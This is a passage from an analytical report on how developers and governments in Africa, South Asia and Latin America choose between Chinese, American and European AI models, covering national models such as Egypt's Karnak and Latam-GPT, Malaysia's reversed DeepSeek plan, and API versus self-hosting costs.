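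Xinhua is Chinese state media, and its point about expense applies mainly to closed American services. Adapting Qwen would probably cost much less than paying for one, but Llama and Gemma are also free to download, and Munga reports that Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train as Qwen 3. Qwen's advantage over the open American models was therefore probably that it handled the languages better and was easier to train.

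Sunbird built its newer preview model on Gemma because it wanted a model that could handle speech and fit on a phone. Speech matters most in areas where fewer people can read. Xinhua's October 2026 article doesn't mention Gemma, although Sunbird had been using it since at least June.

### Companies that mix suppliers

The Nigerian company Curacel, which processes insurance claims and detects fraud, uses Z.ai's GLM models alongside Western ones. It found that the Chinese models did about as well for less money on high-volume tasks such as writing code, extracting and classifying data, and answering customers. This account comes from Xinhua, as does the one about JibuDocs, the Kenyan legal search tool. Xinhua does not name the Western models or say which tasks Curacel still gives them.

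Larger companies elsewhere have adopted a similar practice, which analysts at the bank UBS call "model routing". They send simple requests to cheap models, including Chinese ones, and reserve expensive models for complex reasoning, critical code and very long documents. Such a company has a default model for each kind of task, and the suppliers may come from different countries.

In India, two prominent start-ups built on models from the French company Mistral. Sarvam AI released Sarvam-M in May 2025 after training Mistral Small further for Indian languages, mathematics and programming. Krutrim, founded by Bhavish Aggarwal of the taxi company Ola, had built its Krutrim-2 model on Mistral NeMo a few months earlier. Sarvam has since trained larger models of its own from scratch.

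Two Latin American companies chose American models. Maritaca AI, a Brazilian start-up, made its first Sabiá models in 2023, mainly by further training Meta's original LLaMA on Portuguese text. Mercado Libre, the region's largest online marketplace, used OpenAI's closed GPT-4o for Verdi, a platform on which its programmers build AI tools. OpenAI published its account of Verdi to promote its products, so it deserves the same caution as Xinhua's.

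None of these four companies started from a Chinese model, but their choices are weak evidence of what they would pick today. Maritaca, Mercado Libre and Krutrim chose their models before Qwen3 came out in April 2025, and Sarvam-M appeared only a month after it. The African examples come largely from a news agency that was looking for users of Chinese AI. A handful of cases gathered this way can show why companies choose a model, but not each country's share of the market.

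### Do developers prefer Chinese models or open ones?

Sunbird's choices look much more like a preference for open models than for Chinese ones. The team wanted weights it could retrain on Ugandan text. It chose Alibaba's Qwen when that model did best in its tests, and Google's weights when it needed speech on a phone. Munga draws the same conclusion about African developers in general. Curacel does not seem to require open models, and Mercado Libre chose a closed one.

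Downloads of new American models support this view. Lambert and Brand devised a measure that compares each model with others of similar size at the same age:

relative adoption = (the model's downloads, a given number of days after release) ÷ (downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size, the same number of days after its release)

A model that scores above 1 is among the ten most popular in its class. OpenAI's largest open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 20 six months after its release. Two well-known Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7, stayed below 1 throughout. Developers evidently download American open-weight models in large numbers when a suitable one is available.

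*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for those whose authors had used a language model in their research, rather than only mentioned one. Papers that relied on a single model family are the most informative, because their authors had to choose. In the first half of 2026, 44% of these papers used an open-weight family, and about 60% of those used a Chinese one. Llama's share of all single-family papers was 8.6%, down from 12% in 2025. Dunivin concludes that the recent growth in open-weight use is a move towards Chinese models that happen to be open, rather than towards open models in general.

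But Chinese open-weight models are much more common in papers with authors at Chinese institutions. After adjusting for other differences between the papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of these papers used one, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. In the second group, about twice as many papers (18.5%) used a non-Chinese open-weight model.

Jin and colleagues find, by contrast, that Chinese and American researchers engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. The results probably differ because many papers compare several models, and including a model in a comparison is a much weaker sign of preference than relying on it alone. In Dunivin's 2026 sample, Qwen appears in 62% of the papers that use more than one model family.

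Jin and colleagues also found that American patents hardly ever mention Chinese models, even though researchers at American companies use them openly in their papers. They suspect that companies leave the names out for legal reasons. If companies elsewhere also avoid naming the models they use, public examples will understate how many build on Qwen or DeepSeek.

Chinese companies have had the most to offer developers who just want good open weights, with frequent releases, many sizes and mostly permissive licences. Western companies are now competing harder. 凤凰网 reports that in autumn 2026 Meta published Muse-Glimmer-30B under a standard permissive licence and Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, and that by the end of November developers had downloaded them 1.25 million and 2.44 million times respectively. If Munga is right about what African developers want, some of them will probably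 switch to these Western models.

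## Which models have governments chosen?

Governments in Africa, South Asia and Latin America seem to have chosen American models more often than Chinese ones. Of eleven reasonably well-documented choices, six depend on American suppliers, two on Alibaba's Qwen and one on France's Mistral. The other two are models that Indian teams trained from scratch. The real gap between the United States and China is probably smaller, because American companies publicise their agreements with ministries, while a ministry can download a Chinese model without telling anyone.

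Some of the eleven are much further along than others. Several are memorandums of understanding, which record a plan to cooperate but usually don't commit either side to buy or build anything. Others are models that developers can download, but there is little sign yet of a public service that uses them. Two, in Nigeria and Egypt, are government chatbots already open to the public.

### What a government controls

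A government can pay for a closed foreign service, adapt a foreign open-weight model, train its own model (alone or with its neighbours), or spread its work across several suppliers.

| Choice | What the government controls | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Closed foreign service | Which staff use it and what information they send | The provider, for the model, its price and continued access |
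| Adapted open-weight model | Its own copy, the data it adds, where the model runs and when to replace it | The original developer, for newer versions; usually foreign chips |
| Model trained from scratch | The design, the training data and the finished weights | Usually foreign chips, and money to keep training new versions |
| Several suppliers | How much work each supplier gets | Each supplier, for the part it provides |

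Sharma (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that a government can keep its copy of downloaded weights for ever, something foreign telecom equipment never offered.

Using several suppliers gives a government bargaining power, though not control over any one product. Sharma gives the example of Ethiopia, which in 2006 accepted $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build its phone network with the Chinese company ZTE. Ethiopia lost so much leverage that it eventually split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. Huawei is also Chinese, so the split made Ethiopia less dependent on ZTE but not on China.

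When a government announces a "national model", it has usually adapted someone else's. Egypt, Nigeria, Uganda and the Latin American project Latam-GPT all started from foreign weights. Among these cases, only India's government has paid for large models built without a foreign base.

### National models with foreign foundations

Egypt launched its national model, Karnak, on 11 February 2026. ITIDA, the state agency that promotes the technology industry, described Karnak in *Egypt Launches National AI Language Model As Global Leaders Gather in Cairo* (2026) as a foundation for Egyptian start-ups, companies and public bodies, and claimed that it was the highest-ranking Arabic model of its size. The statement did not mention that Karnak began as a Chinese model. The Applied Innovation Center, part of Egypt's communications ministry, names the base model as Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B in *Karnak*,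 the technical description that accompanies the weights.

The Egyptian team changed more of the original model than most adapters do. It added layers, increasing the model from about 30 billion parameters to about 40 billion. It also adjusted the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model to process, so that it splits Arabic words into fewer pieces and the same sentence takes less computing. The team then continued pretraining the model and finished by training it on sample instructions and answers. Karnak's licence allows commercial use.

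At the launch, the ministry also announced two tools running on Karnak: a tutor for Arabic and Egyptian history in high schools, and an assistant that explains regulations to citizens and small businesses. In August 2026 it opened a pilot of Karnak Chat, a free chatbot on the web and Google Play, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Egypt Launches Karnak Chat, an Arabic AI Assistant Built on Local LLM*. This time the ministry acknowledged that the developers had improved "global open-source models", though neither MENA Startup Digest nor the summary in Telecompaper's *Egyptian government launches pilot version of Karnak Chat* mentions Qwen. Egyptian users would have little reason to suspect that the chatbot is built on a Chinese model.

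The ministry promotes Karnak as a contribution to digital sovereignty because software that uses it can run in Egyptian data centres. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt, Microsoft Explore Integration of Arabic LLM Karnak with Azure Cloud* reports that the ministry has also discussed running Karnak on Microsoft's cloud infrastructure in Egypt. If the talks lead to a contract, an American company will host Egypt's sovereign model, which is built on a Chinese base model.

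Nigeria's communications ministry launched N-ATLAS, a language model that Awarri built on Llama-3 8B from the American company Meta, on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly in September 2025. We Are Tech Africa's *Nigeria Launches N-ATLAS, an AI Language Model* describes it as a first version. Developers can download the model, but its availability doesn't show that any ministry relies on it.

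The Nigerian system that citizens can use is GovGuide Nigeria, a chatbot that the same ministry launched on 21 May 2026 with Meta, Nigeria's national AI centre and a local developer, Publica AI. It answers spoken and written questions about government services in several languages, and the ministry called it fully operational, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Communications Ministry, Meta Launch GovGuide Nigeria, an AI-Powered Government Services Chatbot*. It covers more than 35 federal ministries and 60 agencies and is available on the web and through WhatsApp, according to ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria unveils AI public services platform*. Llama is the most likely model behind it because Meta is involved, but that is a guess. Even if GovGuide uses another model, people who reach it through WhatsApp are using an app that Meta owns.

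Latam-GPT, the main regional project in Latin America, also started from Llama. The team took the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and trained it further on Latin American text, including material from libraries, universities and public bodies. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence leads the project, which includes dozens of institutions across the region. Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, launched Latam-GPT on 10 February 2026, a day before Karnak. The budget was about $550,000, much of it from the regional development bank CAF. Training a model of that size from scratch would have cost many times more.

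The team trained the first version on Amazon's cloud and planned to move later work to a supercomputer in northern Chile. Latam-GPT is meant to be a base for products made by developers, companies and governments, so its success will depend on what they build. Digevo, a Chilean company, was one of the first to announce plans for it, and wanted to use it in customer service for airlines and shops. Latin American institutions control the text they add and the finished weights, but the model's knowledge of the world still comes largely from Meta's training.

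### Agreements with foreign companies

Rwanda chose a closed service, Anthropic's Claude. In a memorandum the two announced on 17 February 2026, Anthropic promised to give government developers access to Claude and to support the health ministry's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and deaths in childbirth (Anthropic, 2026). The memorandum also formalises an education arrangement from autumn 2025, which covered Claude Pro licences for educators, AI training for public servants and a Claude-based learning assistant for eight African countries.

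The education programme is the most concrete part. The announcement doesn't include a price, the number of government developers or a date for any health service. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, published by Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, describes the memorandum as a framework for cooperation. Rwanda has a second American partner. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million programme to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics, starting in Rwanda.

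Brazil's federal government is an earlier customer for closed American models. In June 2024, Reuters reported that the solicitor general's office had hired OpenAI, through Microsoft's Azure cloud, to help screen lawsuits against the government and spot those that needed action. The users are government lawyers, so most Brazilians would never see the system. Such tools get far less publicity than national models, though they may do more work.

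Morocco signed with Mistral, a European supplier. On 12 September 2025 the company and Morocco's digital ministry agreed to cooperate on training and applied research, according to TechAfrica News' *Morocco Signs Strategic AI Partnership with France's Mistral AI* (2025). They launched a joint laboratory in January 2026 (MWN Lifestyle, 2026). MEA Tech Watch's *Morocco Launches 'Maroc IA 2030' Roadmap To Strengthen AI Governance, Digital Sovereignty* lists prototypes, reusable components and model evaluations among the laboratory's planned work.

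The first results came in September 2026. One tool distinguishes Darija, the Arabic that Moroccans speak, from other varieties of Arabic. The other is a version of Mistral's speech-recognition model, Voxtral, adapted to Darija. According to Boussoufli (2026), in *Le Maroc développe une IA capable de comprendre la darija*, it can keep transcribing when a speaker switches into French or English, as Moroccans often do.

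Accounts differ on whether outsiders can use these tools yet. *وزارة الانتقال الرقمي وMistral AI تطلقان حلولا للذكاء الاصطناعي تدعم الدارجة المغربية*, on the government portal Maroc.ma, announced them as open-source releases, while Boussoufli wrote that the release was still to come. The minister responsible for AI, Ahmed Rahhou, later told a parliamentary committee on 10 November that the speech model was still in joint development and that the ministry was working on publishing it, according to the Moroccan news site Alyaoum24 (2026). His account suggests that the full release had not happened.

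Rahhou also described much larger plans, including Morocco's first national open-source language model in 2027. The ministry is preparing 10,000 hours of transcribed Darija speech and a collection of about 85,000 public documents. It also wants assistants that answer legal questions and guide people who are starting a business, but none is in service yet. In *Morocco is building an AI plan. And Darija is part of it*, El Khyat (2026) describes the data collection and announcements as only a beginning. Mistral has a role in the speech tools, but it is unclear whether the 2027 model will start from Mistral's weights, so the company can't yet be counted as the supplier of Morocco's national model.

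Morocco has tried to get foreign help while keeping national control. The minister who signed the Mistral agreement, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, called this a "third digital way", according to Morocco World News. In June 2026 her ministry also agreed to test AI in public services with Orange Maroc, the local arm of a French telecom company (We Are Tech Africa, *Orange Maroc Partners With Government to Expand AI Deployment*).

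### India's own models and its American services

India has spent far more than the others on its own models. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of roughly $1.25 billion, part of which pays for computing power for start-ups and universities. In April 2025 the government picked Sarvam AI as the first company to build a "sovereign" model under the programme, and gave it access to 4,096 high-end Nvidia chips for six months.

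A month later, the company released Sarvam-M, an adaptation of Mistral Small that was separate from the government programme. The programme produced Sarvam's 30-billion and 105-billion-parameter models, which the company trained from scratch and presented in Delhi in February 2026. It published the weights soon afterwards. Sarvam has more control over these models than Egypt and Nigeria have over theirs, because it chose all the training text and could repeat the process, but it still trained them on American chips.

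BharatGen, a group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, is the programme's main academic project. It presented Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model for 22 Indian languages, at the same event. Both teams aim to supply developers and public services, and neither model has nearly as many users in India as ChatGPT.

The authority that runs Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, was using Sarvam's technology before the new models appeared. In March 2025 it agreed to use the company's tools for voice services and fraud alerts in several languages. The tools run on the authority's own machines so that personal data stays there.

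India's government also helps to spread American AI. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with the education ministry and the national council for technical education to give about 500,000 ChatGPT licences to teachers and students.

India treats foreign chatbots and foreign open-weight models differently. In January 2025 the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices because confidential information might leak. Within days the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's open-weight model on Indian servers. The two positions are consistent if the main worry is where the data goes. Vaishnaw's announcement is not evidence that ministries went on to use the model.

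### Countries with plans but no clear supplier

Kenya published a national AI strategy in March 2025. In July 2026 it joined Benin, Namibia, Nigeria, Togo and the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, in launching ATLAS Umoja AI. *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the initiative is meant to extend Nigeria's approach to language models across Africa. *FG, partners unveil pan-African AI platform to promote indigenous languages* (Nnamani, 2026) describes its aim as speeding up the development of models that understand African languages, cultures and indigenous knowledge. If Kenya copied Nigeria's approach exactly, it would start from Llama. It could instead keep Nigeria's methods for gathering data and choose a newer base model, as Sunbird did in Uganda.

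Ethiopia's state AI institute, founded in 2020, develops tools for Amharic and other Ethiopian languages. Its work suggests the government wants to build locally, but doesn't show which large model ministries will use. DeepSeek's share of Ethiopian chatbot users doesn't show this either, since those users made their own choices.

Pakistan's federal IT board agreed in late 2024 to develop an Urdu language model with the mobile operator Jazz and the National University of Sciences and Technology. The cabinet approved a national AI policy in July 2025. Sharma notes that Huawei has pledged to train 300,000 people in Pakistan, but this does not mean the government has chosen a model. Bangladesh's government has paid for Bangla language software, including speech recognition, since the 2010s. That work could help it adapt a large model from any country.

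Brazil's federal plans are larger. In July 2024 the government presented a four-year national AI plan worth 23 billion reais (about $4 billion), which includes a powerful supercomputer and language models in Portuguese. The plan favors national capacity, but in the meantime one federal office, the solicitor general's, has contracted with OpenAI.

### Malaysia's short-lived sovereign AI

Malaysia has made the best-documented attempt to adopt Chinese AI as national infrastructure. On 19 May 2025 its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would run DeepSeek on servers with Huawei's Ascend chips. Teo described DeepSeek as an "open-sourced sovereign LLM" for Malaysia, according to The Wire China. Bloomberg reported a plan for 3,000 Huawei units by 2026.

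The announcement was poorly timed, coming six days after the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world might break American export rules. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, seized on the announcement as proof that a complete Chinese AI stack had arrived abroad. Malaysia was also negotiating with Washington over tariffs and relied on American chips for its fast-growing data centres.

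Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day without explaining why. The day after that, the trade ministry said that the government had neither reviewed nor endorsed the project, which a private company was leading. Huawei told Bloomberg that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. Sources date the government's reversal differently because they describe different statements. Sharma writes that the government retracted the announcement within a day, and The Wire China writes that the trade ministry disowned it after two.

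Sharma attributes the retreat to American pressure. Lee Chee Leong, a lecturer at the University of Malaya, says such conflicts arise because Malaysian ministries don't always talk to each other. Both explanations are plausible. Poor coordination could explain why a deputy minister presented a private project as national policy, and fear of Washington could explain why the government backed away so fast. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, told The Wire China that a signed agreement with Alibaba and Huawei would attract American attention "in a not-so-positive way".

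Malaysia then publicly leaned towards American suppliers. Its digital ministry is expanding a set of Google AI tools for civil servants, and the 2026 budget names Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as the main companies in AI infrastructure and education, with no mention of Chinese firms. But in August 2025 the deputy prime minister launched NurAI, an Islamic chatbot made with China's DeepSeek and aimed partly at government agencies. Lee thinks Malaysia wants to develop separate American and Chinese AI industries and profit from both.

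The retraction therefore ended a public commitment to Huawei's chips, but it didn't stop anyone in Malaysia from using DeepSeek. A ministry's engineers can download the model's weights in an afternoon, while servers have to be bought and imported.

### How AI Singapore changes its base model

Singapore's government has used both American and Chinese models with much less controversy. Its national AI programme, AI Singapore, develops the SEA-LION family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It trained the first, fairly small versions from scratch in 2023. In 2024 it adapted Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2. In 2025 it released versions based on Gemma 3 and then, in November, on Alibaba's Qwen3. The flagship is now based on the Chinese model, but the programme also kept the Google version.

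Like Sunbird, AI Singapore can keep its text collections and its tests of whether a model handles Thai, Indonesian or Tamil well when it changes base models. Sharma describes the region's mix of American and Chinese base models as a sophisticated hedge, and calls a ministry that could retrain on an American model within months "a shopper". Singapore has money and engineers that most African ministries lack, so its example shows only that a well-equipped government can switch. Sunbird's move between Qwen and Gemma is better evidence that a small team in a poorer country can do the same.

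### Counting the suppliers

The table lists the eleven cases by the country that supplied the model or its base. Sunflower appears once, under China, because the version Uganda's ICT ministry presented as a national achievement used Qwen.

| Supplier | Government choice | Date | Intended users | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Brazil: OpenAI models through Azure | June 2024 | Government lawyers | Contract |
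| United States | India: ChatGPT licences | August 2025 | Teachers and students | Licence programme |
| United States | Nigeria: N-ATLAS, from Llama 3 | September 2025 | Developers | Model released |
| United States | Latam-GPT, from Llama 3.1 | February 2026 | Developers and institutions | Model launched |
| United States | Rwanda: Claude | February 2026 | State developers, educators, health ministry | Three-year memorandum |
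| United States | Nigeria: GovGuide, with Meta | May 2026 | The public | Working service |
| China | Uganda: Sunflower, from Qwen 3 | 2025 | Developers and public programmes | Model released |
| China | Egypt: Karnak, from Qwen3 | February 2026 | Developers and the public | Model released, chatbot in pilot |
| France | Morocco: speech tools with Mistral | September 2025 | Public services and developers | First tools presented |
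| India | Sarvam's 30B and 105B models | February 2026 | Developers and public services | Models released |
| India | BharatGen's Param2 | February 2026 | Developers and public services | Model launched |

Two of these entries are debatable because GovGuide's model is uncertain and Sunbird, not the ministry, picked Qwen in Uganda. Without them, the United States would lead China five to one instead of six to two, but there are too few cases to rely much on either ratio.

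The American and Chinese entries differ more clearly in the kind of agreement than in number. All three closed services are American. Both Chinese entries are adaptations of downloaded weights, which required no contract with Alibaba. Chinese models have entered government because engineers chose them, which is also how they spread among developers generally.

The list covers only seven of the more than 100 countries in the Global South, plus one regional project, and it favours launches that ministries or companies chose to publicise. It probably misses many ordinary purchases, such as AI features included in a ministry's existing Microsoft or Google subscription, as well as models that officials run privately. Missing the purchases would understate America's share, and missing the privately run models would probably understate China's.

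Europe accounts for one of the eleven cases. Mistral AI advertises mostly European public-sector customers, including a French ministry, the government of Luxembourg and the European Patent Office. Singapore's defence ministry is an exception. Indian start-ups have also built on Mistral's weights, but India's government paid for models that don't use them. In Morocco, Mistral has so far helped produce a dialect detector and a speech-recognition model, but the ministry has not yet used either in a public service.

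## How far does price decide the choice?

Price matters little to someone who uses a free chatbot, but a great deal to a company that serves many poor customers. Chinese models also have a less clear price advantage than they used to. The best American models still cost many times more than the popular Chinese ones, but OpenAI's cheapest current model costs less per token than DeepSeek's.

### Three ways to pay

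Chatbot users pay nothing or a monthly subscription. Developers usually pay for an API by the token, and the rate is usually higher for output (the answer) than for input (the question and any instructions or documents sent with it). Teams that host an open-weight model instead pay for computers and engineers, plus power and cooling if they own the machines.

In November 2026 Mistral's chatbot had a free plan and a Pro plan at $14.99 a month, according to Mistral's *Pricing*. Its Mistral Large model cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens through the API. Customers could also host Mistral's models themselves, though commercial users might need a licence.

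Open weights let other companies host a model and sell access to it, so a developer can use a Chinese model without its own server or an account with a Chinese company. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists DeepSeek and eight other sellers of the same model. Luminal charges slightly less than DeepSeek's lowest rate, while Telnyx charges twice as much.

### What the models cost now

Suppose that a farming advice service has 50,000 users who each get through 1,000 tokens a day, or 50 million tokens in all. Each request carries instructions and background documents as well as the farmer's question, so assume that 40 million of those tokens are input and 10 million are output. With prices per million tokens and a 30-day month:

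monthly cost = 30 × (40 × input price + 10 × output price)

| Model | Developer | Input price | Output price | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, United States | $8.00 | $40.00 | $21,600 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI, United States | $0.10 | $0.50 | $270 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | $1.40 | $4.40 | $3,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (off-peak) | DeepSeek, China | $0.15 | $0.60 | $360 |
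| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral, France | $0.50 | $1.50 | $1,050 |

The American prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and from OpenAI, and the DeepSeek prices come from Merge. The GLM-5.2 prices come from Mistral, which resells the model, and Fortune (2026) gives the same output price for Z.ai. Mistral's newer flagship, Mistral Large 4, has been in public preview since October. Puter's *Mistral API Pricing* (2026) lists it at $1.36 and $4.18, but Puter's prices don't always match Mistral's own.

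DeepSeek charges double at peak times, which are 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The later period runs from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. in Nairobi, when a Kenyan business is likely to be busy. In São Paulo both periods fall between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., so a Brazilian company can pay the lower rate throughout the working day.

In a RAND study, Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as their American rivals, but that range no longer describes the market well. In the farming example, GLM-5.2 costs about a seventh as much as Claude Fable 5.2, just below the range. But DeepSeek's model costs a sixtieth as much as Fable and a third more than GPT-6 Luna. Moonshot's Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, more than a third of Fable's price.

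The saving depends largely on which American model the customer would otherwise buy. OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol, its mid-priced model, which would cost the farming service $5,400 a month. Switching from that to GLM-5.2 would save 44%, which is useful but much less than RAND's ratio implies.

In Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), Eugene Cheah, whose San Francisco company Featherless hosts open models, likens the choice to one between a Ferrari and a Honda. Most farming questions probably don't need a high-end model. But the price per token can mislead, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Many write out long reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for that as output. The same text also takes more tokens in some languages than in English.

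### When is a rented server cheaper?

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, according to DeepSeek (2026), so running it takes a server with several chips. Suppose that a suitable server with eight chips rents for $20 an hour. That comes to $14,400 a month, whether or not anyone is using it. Adding $3,600 for part of an engineer's time brings the total to $18,000. Both figures are illustrative, and real rents vary a lot. The volume at which the server beats an API is:

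break-even volume (millions of tokens a day) = monthly cost of server and staff ÷ (30 × average API price per million tokens)

With four input tokens for every output token, Claude Fable 5.2 averages $14.40 per million tokens and DeepSeek's API averages $0.24 off-peak. The server becomes cheaper than Claude at about 42 million tokens a day. The farming service already uses more than that, so the server would save it money over Claude, provided that DeepSeek's model answers its questions well enough. The server becomes cheaper than DeepSeek's own API only at 2.5 billion tokens a day, 50 times what the service uses. At its current volume, the service would pay $18,000 a month for the server, compared with $360 for the API.

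Idle time explains much of this. Fifty million tokens a day averages about 580 a second, probably a small fraction of what the server could process. DeepSeek and the other hosts can keep their machines busier by sharing them among many customers. If the service could stop renting the server for 12 hours every night, its monthly cost would fall to $10,800 and its break-even volume to 1.5 billion tokens a day.

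The formula also assumes that one server can handle the load. At 2.5 billion tokens a day, it would have to process about 29,000 a second, or 87,000 if all the requests arrived within eight working hours. That could well take several servers, which would raise the break-even volume further.

Smaller models are cheaper to run, but their API prices are lower too. Mistral charges $0.15 per million tokens for Ministral 3 8B, which has about eight billion parameters. If one modest chip rents for $1 an hour, or $720 a month, running the model on it is cheaper than using the API only above 160 million tokens a day, even without staff costs.

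A small company has a better reason to host a model itself if it has changed the model. Few would do so just to save money on a standard API. No API price list includes a version that a team has retrained on its own Ugandan radio transcripts, and OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users. Self-hosting also makes more sense for a team that already owns a suitable computer. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from the American research group Epoch AI, reports that the best open models for a consumer graphics chip trail the leading models by a year or less.

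### The JibuDocs comparison

JibuDocs, a Kenyan legal search tool, is a striking African example of savings from Chinese AI. Sentai Simons, who adapted a Chinese open model using about a million legal files, put the cost at $25,000, compared with more than $1 million for Claude. Simons told Xinhua that the saving was "the difference between having a business and not having a business".

Xinhua does not explain the Claude estimate, but the October 2026 prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* allow a rough check. If each file contains 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 English words, reading every file once would take 10 billion input tokens. JibuDocs turns paper records into searchable databases, so Claude might also have to write out the full text of each file, adding 10 billion output tokens.

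| Job | Claude Fable 5.1, standard price | Claude Haiku 4.5, batch price |
|---|---|---|
| Read a million files | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Read them and write out the text | $600,000 | $30,000 |

Batch pricing gives a 50% discount for work that can wait. Simons's estimate is plausible for Anthropic's most expensive general model, especially if the files are long or the figure includes years of customers' questions, but it is implausibly high as the minimum cost of preparing these files with Claude unless they are far longer than assumed here. GPT-6 Luna could do the larger job for about $6,000 at its standard price, if its transcriptions were good enough.

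The two sides of the comparison also seem to cover different things. The $25,000 is for development and maintenance, and it is unclear whether it includes the computers that answer customers' searches. A version built on Claude would have needed developers too, so their pay belongs on both sides. The business also did not start with cheap Chinese AI. CodeX's *JibuDocs*, an entry in a Stanford directory of legal technology, dates the company to 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

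Simons was also comparing an open model with a closed one, although Gemma and Llama are free to download too. *The New York Times* makes the same comparison in a passage quoted in Human Progress' *China's AI is surging across Africa*, which reports that thousands of African developers turned to Chinese models in the past year.

### Who notices the price?

Most chatbot users never see the price difference between Chinese and American models because they use free plans, as Wang and Siler-Evans point out. A student in Lagos who uses ChatGPT or DeepSeek for free has no reason to care what a million tokens costs. The limits on each free plan matter more. In July 2026, free users of ChatGPT's work and coding tools had access to OpenAI's mid-range model, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*.

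A typical $20 monthly subscription to an American chatbot costs about 2,600 Kenyan shillings or 32,000 Nigerian naira, a serious expense for many people in Kenya and Nigeria. Their realistic alternative may be a free chatbot that is also American.

The farming service can afford much less. Claude Fable 5.2 would cost it 43 cents per user each month. If farmers paid 50 cents, that would leave seven cents for staff, marketing and everything else. DeepSeek's model or GPT-6 Luna would cost less than one cent per user. The service has to choose a cheap model, but the costs of these two differ by only $90 a month across all 50,000 users, so the quality of their answers should matter far more than price in choosing between them.

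A law firm with 20 lawyers may care less about price, because one better answer could be worth more than its monthly AI bill. Larger companies often split the work among models. Fortune reports that the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM, and that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for simpler coding tasks.

Even so, most American companies have not followed them. In July 2026, 6.1% of businesses that paid for AI were customers of platforms that offer open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Companies with poorer customers have a stronger reason to switch, but nobody has published a comparable figure for Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

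Exchange rates add a risk that American companies don't face. Anthropic accepts payment only in US dollars, and DeepSeek also lists its API prices in dollars. If the naira lost a fifth of its value against the dollar, a Nigerian company's bill would rise by 25% in naira while its customers kept paying the old price. With DeepSeek, the percentage increase would be the same, but on a much smaller bill.

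Some developers struggle to pay at all. Anthropic takes major credit cards for standard accounts and offers invoicing to large customers, which is little help to a small developer without a card. A Nairobi developer wrote on Product Hunt, a site for launching new products, that every AI platform they had tried required an American card or an account with the payment company Stripe. The developer built Fikra API, which sells access to models through M-Pesa, Airtel Money and other local payment services, starting at about $1. The claim about AI platforms is too sweeping and helps to sell Fikra, but the service shows how a local reseller could steer developers towards the models it offers.

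Local computing is scarce too. Epoch AI notes that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand exceeds supply. A Kenyan company that wants to host its own model will often have to rent a server abroad, and usually pay for it in dollars as well.

### Will Chinese models stay cheaper?

Chinese companies have some lasting cost advantages. In *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (2026), Ngai and Leung put the average pay of a Chinese AI engineer at about $57,000 a year, far below American levels, and add that data centres benefit from cheaper electricity and local subsidies. Chinese businesses are reluctant to pay for software, which pushes AI companies to look for customers abroad and accept thin margins.

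But prices for AI of any given quality fall so fast that a lead can disappear within months. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate:

months to close a price gap = 12 × ln(price ratio) ÷ ln(13)

If the cheaper supplier's prices stay fixed, a fourfold price gap closes in about six and a half months and a sixfold gap in a little over eight. But the cheaper supplier normally cuts prices too, and the gap can last as long as both cut at the same pace. The rate of decline also varies widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only about threefold on a harder one.

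Prices for American models have recently fallen much faster at the cheap end. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026 at $1 per million input tokens. Three weeks later it cut the price to $0.20, crediting more efficient systems, though Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that cheap Chinese models had also put pressure on the company. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, arrived on 22 September at half that price, according to Yotta Labs (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* reports OpenAI's claim that a task that cost $1 on leading models a year earlier cost about six cents on GPT-5.6 Luna. That is a roughly 17-fold fall, somewhat faster than Epoch AI's average.

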